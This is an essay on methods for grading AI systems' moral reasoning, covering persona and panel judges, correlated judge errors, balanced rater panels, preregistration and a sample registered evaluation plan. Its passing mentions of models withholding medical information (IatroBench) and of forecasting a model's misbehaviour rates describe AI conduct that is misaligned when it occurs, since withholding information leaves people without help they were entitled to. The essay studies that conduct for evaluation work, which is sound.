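Recruiting people with opposed values is expensive, so researchers have tried assigning beliefs to model judges instead. Rahman and colleagues gave model judges the demographic profiles and COVID-19 beliefs of human participants. After a debate, these persona judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for model judges without personas. Because the persona judges were right more often than the people they represented, they can't have been reproducing those people's judgments closely.

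Carro and colleagues found that an assigned belief can also be too rigid. Claude Sonnet 4 judged 91.4% of specific claims correctly when its instructions included a true general belief, but only 13.1% when they included a false one. After it read the debates, the gap widened, to 93.4% and 8.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, and its accuracy with false beliefs rose from 3.5% to 20.2% after the debates. Both models are well behind the best current ones, which might respond differently.

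A judge told to believe that the doctor should tell the man may take this as an order to defend that verdict. It would then show a larger agreement effect than most people who hold that view do. The biases of two exaggerated personas might cancel out in the average, but their marks would be a poor measure of quality.

Model judges on a panel also tend to conform to the majority. When Carro and colleagues had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss a debate, judges in the minority changed their answers 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%, and overall accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. But discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that mixed different models and demographic personas.

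Even judges that never talk to each other tend to make the same mistakes. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, the panel is worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.206 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.391 and nine judges were worth 2.18. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, where independent judges would almost never all fail together. As *n* grows, the formula approaches 1/*ρ*, so with these correlations no number of extra judges would be worth more than about 4.9 or 2.6 independent ones.

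*Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. Mixing families is still worthwhile because the choice of judges can change which answer wins. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports that judges from all four families tested favoured their own family's answers. But two personas that run on one model can disagree strongly about the verdict and both miss that nobody has asked the man what he wants to know.

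Opposed written specifications are more useful because researchers can use them, like rubrics written by people who disagree, to test whether a ranking depends on a particular value. One specification might say that a patient's right to information takes priority unless he has waived it, and another that the family normally speaks for him. People who hold each view should write or approve its specification, since a researcher who rejects a view may describe it badly.

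To find out whether personas can replace people for a particular study, a researcher could have both grade the same sample of answers. The researcher should compare their grades separately for each side, because if the "tell him" and "respect the family" personas are each too generous to their own side, the panel's average could match the human average even though both personas are wrong.

### Objections and replies

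One objection is that a panel balanced on one question may be lopsided on others. Balancing it on three yes-or-no questions requires eight groups, or 160 raters at 20 per group. Some views also don't fit either side, such as the view that the doctor should first ask the man how much he wants to know. In practice, researchers can balance the panel on the verdict on which the answers differ, record the raters' other views, and check whether any of those also predict the marks. Choosing that verdict still reflects the researcher's opinion about which disagreements matter.

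Equal numbers can also create false balance. Researchers shouldn't seek out supporters of informing the man's employer just to fill half a panel. But they use a balanced panel to compare reasoning, not to vote on the verdict, and a high mark for an argument needn't mean that its conclusion is right. People with mistaken general views can also be competent judges of particular claims. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 sceptics judged claims correctly 62.0% of the time before any debate, compared with 64.2% for people with mainstream views. This defence of balanced panels is weaker when raters mark how well an answer weighs competing considerations. If one side weighs them badly, giving its raters half the influence will make those marks worse.

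Raters may also score strategically. Suppose honest raters on both sides give 9 to a strong answer they agree with and 5 to an equally strong one they reject, so a balanced panel's average is 7 for each answer. If the raters who would tell him start giving 10 and 1, the "tell him" answer averages 7.5 and the other averages 5. If both sides do this, the answers tie again, but a weak argument can now score as highly as a strong one.

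Researchers can make strategic scoring harder by not telling raters how the panel was chosen. They can also have raters compare two answers that reach the same verdict, so that partisans have nothing to gain from favoring either one, although this can't show how answers with different verdicts compare. Including deliberately weakened answers helps to catch strategic scoring. A rater who gives top marks to both the strong and the weak version of an argument for a verdict they favor may be scoring strategically or may have missed the flaw, but either way those marks are little use for judging quality.

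The hardest objection to answer is that this method takes a lot of time and recruiting. Rahman and colleagues screened 650 people to find 68 judges, whose 896 sessions took about 11 minutes each, or about 164 hours in total. Experts on the less popular side can be harder to find. At the rate in the Jeddah survey, a researcher would have to screen about 180 clinicians to find 20 who would withhold information at a family's request.

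Researchers could instead keep an unbalanced panel, average each side separately and give the two averages equal weight. This removes the majority's advantage but loses precision. If individual marks vary equally on both sides, a panel of 89 clinicians who would tell and 11 who would not is only as precise as a balanced panel of about 39.

A study with little money could ask every rater to consider the opposite, which costs almost nothing, and use the opposed panel only for a sample of the most divisive dilemmas. If the cheaper evaluators rank the models in the same order as both sides of that panel, there is less reason to pay for opposed raters on the remaining dilemmas.

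## Preregistering the evaluation

A researcher's values can affect an evaluation even if every rater is fair. Suppose a team compares two AI systems on moral dilemmas, and the first model judge prefers the system the team expected to lose. The team reads the judge's explanations, finds several unconvincing, and tries another judge. It would not have read them so closely if it had liked the result. The team can revise the prompt, the rubric, the choice of dilemmas, the rules for excluding answers, and the score difference that counts as a win in the same way. Each choice may be reasonable, but the published paper may mention only the last version.

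### Twelve analyses of one comparison

Suppose the team has three judges and four prompts, which gives twelve possible analyses. The two systems are in fact equally good, but each analysis has the usual 5% chance of finding a significant difference anyway. If the analyses were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46.

A team that only wants a win for its favourite would still have a 26% chance of finding one (1 − 0.975¹²). If the team can also choose between two rubrics and two sets of dilemmas, it has 48 possible analyses, and the chance of at least one false positive in either direction is 91%.

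Real analyses aren't independent, because they use the same answers. A clumsy answer is likely to lose marks from every judge under every prompt. If all twelve analyses always gave the same result, the chance of a false positive would stay at 5%.

The actual risk of a false positive probably lies in between, depending on which design choices affect the results. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models rate sentences and check factual answers under different designs, and found that results depended most on which model did the judging. If the prompts made no difference and the three judges were independent, the team would have three chances of a false positive instead of twelve, for a total risk of 14%.

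This arithmetic assumes that false positives occur by chance, in which case repeating the evaluation with new dilemmas would usually expose them. On moral questions, a judge's result may instead come from a stable leaning, which would persist with new dilemmas. A team is likely to find a judge's explanations most sensible when the judge shares the team's views, so choosing a judge on that basis can unintentionally bring the team's values into the result.

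Direct evidence that researchers' opinions affect their analyses is disputed. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) studied 158 researchers in 71 teams. The researchers stated their views on immigration policy, then analysed the same data on whether immigration affects support for social programmes. An earlier version, *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, reports that pro-immigration teams estimated more positive effects and anti-immigration teams more negative ones. But a reanalysis, *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, found that the association was not robust and depended on a coding error.

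### How often such choices change a conclusion

There is much better evidence that the choices themselves matter, whatever motivates them. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) studied research that uses language models to label texts and then analyzes the labels statistically. They call it *LLM hacking* when the choice of model, prompt or settings leads to a wrong conclusion, intentionally or not.

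They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and at least five prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in the UK take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They tested each one with human labels and with each set of model labels, and counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels.

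Their overall error rate is

(false positives + missed differences + reversed differences) / 2,

where the first rate covers hypotheses with no significant difference in the human labels, and the other two cover hypotheses with one. For GPT-4o this is (26.3% + 31.7% + 4.3%)/2, or about 31%. For the smallest models it was about 50%. These are the risks for an honest researcher who picks one reasonable prompt.

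A researcher looking for a particular result could usually produce it by choosing the model and prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. For those with a real difference, some combination hid it in 98.1% of cases and reversed it in 68.3%. Even with only the seven best models, the first two figures were still about 70%.

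These percentages don't transfer directly to moral grading. Baumann and colleagues treated human labels as the truth, which nobody can do for the terminal diagnosis case, and their models date from 2025 or earlier. Some of the "false positives" may also be real differences that there were too few human labels to detect. But errors were most common, approaching 70%, when a result was close to the threshold for statistical significance, and that pattern is likely to hold for moral grades too. Comparing two AI systems of similar quality will often produce a result close to that threshold.

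Checking several models doesn't help if researchers choose which ones to report. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) used 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and analysis to test whether an irrelevant number sways language models, as it often does people. The results ranged from a strong human-like effect to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could report only three models that agree and present them as a robustness test. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) also found that the choice of scoring method could create or reverse a finding about AI safety.

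### Preregistration and registered reports

To *preregister* a study, researchers file their hypotheses, methods and planned analyses on a site such as OSF or AsPredicted, which records the date. They can still change the plan, but they have to report each change and the reason for it. They call the planned tests *confirmatory* and any they add later *exploratory*.

The team with three judges and four prompts could register one judge and one prompt, which would bring its chance of a false positive back to 5%. Alternatively, it could register all twelve analyses, report every result, and count a difference as significant only if its *p*-value is below 0.05/12, or about 0.004. This threshold keeps the overall chance of a false positive at 5% or less however the analyses are correlated, but the team would miss more real differences.

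*Preregistering NLP Research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) describes a further step, the *registered report*, in which reviewers assess the plan before the study begins. Once they accept it, the journal promises to publish the results if the authors follow the plan, so the authors don't need striking results to get published. Reviewers can also correct the design before any data are collected. In a moral evaluation, a reviewer who would respect the family's wish could object to a rubric before anybody knew which system it favoured.

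Psychologists and medical researchers have more experience with both methods. In 2021, Anne Scheel and colleagues found that 96% of ordinary psychology papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of registered reports. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large American trials of treatments for heart disease. They found that 17 of the 30 trials from before 2000, when the public trial registry opened, showed a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 from afterwards.

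Neither comparison was an experiment. Researchers may choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt, and trials changed in other ways after 2000. The evidence for ordinary preregistration is weaker. Vaccaro concludes that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results, but Olmo van den Akker and colleagues found neither pattern when they compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones. This may be because nobody has to check an ordinary preregistration, so it can be vague enough to permit several analyses. Where a journal offers registered reports, they are probably the better choice for a contentious moral evaluation.

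### Use in AI research

In 2021, van Miltenburg and colleagues found only four papers that mentioned preregistration in the main archive of research on language technology. They proposed questions for researchers to answer in advance. For human evaluation, the questions cover who the raters are, what training they get, what they see, and how the researchers choose the outputs. For an analysis of a system's errors, researchers should also record which errors they expect to find.

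Researchers often test AI on public datasets, which complicates preregistration because some of the data exists before the plan does. Van Miltenburg and colleagues think preregistration is still worthwhile if nobody has yet seen the systems' outputs or scores. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) draws on a similar debate in epidemiology, where researchers also mostly analyse data rather than run trials.

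Vaccaro's template adds the choices specific to AI. Researchers give the exact version of each model and the full text of each prompt, including the judge's, and say how they will handle refusals. They also disclose how many prompts and models they tried while developing the study. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a set of reporting criteria, includes whether a public plan existed before anyone built the evaluation.

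Few AI researchers preregister their evaluations yet. In March 2026, *Safety Under Scaffolding* described preregistration as "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". Examples from government institutes are hard to find, but OpenAI has published a detailed one. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 kinds of misbehavior by having it answer messages from earlier users. They predicted that these forecasts would beat those from two simpler methods: assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, and extrapolating from OpenAI's existing tests.

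They registered forecasts in March and revised them in April, after the model's release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected two errors, both of which had favoured their method. The *p*-values, where lower means stronger evidence for the new method, changed as follows:

| | Against the previous model's rates | Against existing tests |
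|---|---|---|
| Forecasts registered in March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts from April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After correcting the errors | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Williams and colleagues reported that the results did not support their main hypothesis. They also said the second result should not count as confirmatory, even though its p-value of 0.047 is below the usual threshold. Without the registered versions, readers could have taken it as confirmatory.

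Some preregistered studies come closer to moral grading. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compares models' moral judgments across languages. The researchers planned to classify each response under one style of reasoning, but many responses mixed styles, so they recorded a main and a secondary style and used only the main one in their tests. *IatroBench* (2026), which tests whether models withhold medical information, committed in advance to rewriting one of its grading prompts if that prompt's scores agreed too little with physicians' scores. The researchers never ran this check because only 7 of the 100 responses that physicians reviewed had scores from that prompt. Both studies list these changes, so readers can judge how much they matter.

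### A plan for comparing two systems

Suppose a company has trained system B on examples of good moral reasoning, and its researchers expect B to reason better than the older system A. Before either system answers a dilemma, they could register the following plan:

- **Hypothesis.** Raters will give B's reasoning higher marks than A's. The smallest difference that matters is 0.3 points on a ten-point scale.
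- **Dilemmas.** People who will not grade the answers write 120 new cases in which honesty conflicts with a family's wishes. The researchers register the full text and drop no case later. If a system refuses to answer, they ask once more, then give it the lowest mark.
- **Systems.** The researchers register each system's exact version, settings and prompt. Their script stops if the version changes, as in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026).
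- **Priors.** A pool of 200 people give their own verdict on every case at least two weeks before grading.
- **Panel.** Six raters grade each case, three from each side, and each rater marks both systems' answers. If the pool has too few people on one side, the researchers recruit more before grading starts.
- **Masking.** Raters see every answer in the same format, without names, and don't know the hypothesis. The analyst sees only codes for the two systems.
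- **Rubric.** Raters mark the five parts of reasoning quality from *Discerning What Matters*, with equal weights. Two philosophers who disagree about the terminal diagnosis case approve the wording.
- **Model judges.** Three judges from different developers grade the same answers, each with a fixed version and one fixed prompt. The researchers record each judge's own verdicts first. They report all three judges' results, but the human marks decide the hypothesis.
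- **Stopping rule.** Grading ends after 1,440 marks (120 cases × 2 answers × 6 raters). Nobody compares the systems before then.
- **Pilot.** The researchers test the instructions on ten other cases and report every version they tried.
- **Changes.** The researchers date and explain every change. If they make one after learning which code belongs to which system, the affected result becomes exploratory. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) follows a stricter rule, under which any recorded deviation makes every claim "descriptive only".

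The main analysis includes an agreement term:

mark = *r* + *c* + *q*B + *a*M.

Here *r* is the rater's leniency and *c* is the effect of the case. B is 1 for system B's answers and 0 for system A's. M is 1 if the answer's verdict matches the rater's prior, 0 if the verdict opposes that prior, and 0.5 if the answer takes no side. Two people who don't know which system wrote an answer decide which verdict it reaches. The researchers estimate *q*, the difference in reasoning quality, and *a*, the agreement effect. The balanced panel should keep agreement from favouring either system, but estimating *a* makes the comparison more precise and shows how much agreement affected the marks.

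The plan also has to specify which results would count against the researchers' expectation. Suppose the pilot suggests that the gap between the systems' average marks varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. With 120 cases, the standard error is 1.1/√120, or about 0.1, so the 95% interval for *q* extends about 0.2 points either way. The researchers could then commit to these conclusions:

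| 95% interval for *q* | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Entirely above 0 | B's reasoning got higher marks |
| Entirely below 0.3 | The result counts against the hypothesis |
| Includes both 0 and 0.3 | The study is inconclusive |

If B is better by 0.3 points, this study has about an 85% chance of detecting it. The second row matters because researchers could otherwise dismiss any disappointing result by saying the study was too small. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) set a smallest effect of this kind before testing whether conversations with AI change people's politics. For models not instructed to argue a side, they could therefore rule out an effect of that size instead of reporting only that they had found none.

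Finally, the researchers estimate *q* separately for raters who sided with honesty on a case and raters who sided with the family. If B leads with one group and trails with the other, the researchers can't claim that B reasons better, whatever the average is.

### Limits and replies

A team can preregister a biased evaluation and follow the plan perfectly. If everyone who writes the dilemmas and the rubric thinks the doctor in a dilemma should disclose what they know, a dated record of the team's choices won't make those choices fairer. The record does let critics see that the team didn't choose the rubric to suit the result, and in a registered report critics can object while the rubric can still be changed.

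Pilots create a related problem, because a team could learn from one which judge favours its system and then register that judge. Vaccaro would make researchers disclose what they tried, which helps if they are honest. But even an honest team might choose a judge because its grades looked right. It is safer to register several judges with different leanings, along with a rule for combining their results. Under the strictest rule, B would win only if every judge preferred it.

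Preregistration can't stop determined fraud either. Van Miltenburg and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could file several plans and reveal only the successful one, or "preregister" a study they had already finished. A public record makes such deception riskier.

Preregistration still lets safety testers explore, as long as they call what they find exploratory. They need that freedom because nobody can list every strange answer in advance, and a tester who notices one should follow it up immediately. If a tester notices that a system never asks what the patient wants to know, the next step could be a registered test on 100 new cases. Researchers can also register a search without knowing what it will find. Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would exceed a rate of about 0.003%, and fixed in advance how they would look for one. They found none, though that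 conclusion assumes their search would catch anything that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 responses.

The economist John Horton and colleagues doubt that preregistration is worth the trouble when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap, quick experiments need it more, because researchers can try hundreds of versions without anyone noticing. Sharing the code isn't enough, since it reproduces only the analysis the researchers chose, not the ones they discarded. A sceptical reader could run the other versions, but reviewers with a deadline seldom have time.

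The most practical objection is that models change fast. A developer may withdraw a registered judge before the study ends, or a better one may appear. Researchers can avoid the first problem by using a judge with downloadable weights and keeping a copy. For the second, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers develop their method on current models, register it, and run the real test on the first suitable model released afterwards. Waiting for a new model becomes an advantage because researchers can't adjust their prompts to suit it before they register.

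They tried this with 20 models and 11 combinations of prompt and settings, on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, and none should have been. In the other, models compared people's food diaries from two consecutive days, and the second day should have been lower in calories about half the time. A result counted as a false finding if it was at least three percentage points too high. On the next model, the false finding disappeared in 17 of 23 cases in the first task and 32 of 44 in the second. In their preregistered test, it disappeared in 6 of 7. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

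The food-diary figure is less impressive than it looks, because three points is a small difference with only 100 diary pairs. False findings carried over to the next model 27% of the time, which is close to the roughly 24% of all valid results in that task that crossed the threshold. Many of the false findings were probably chance results that would have disappeared in any fresh test. That still supports the method, since it provides a fresh test. But waiting for the next model wouldn't remove a moral leaning that most judges share.
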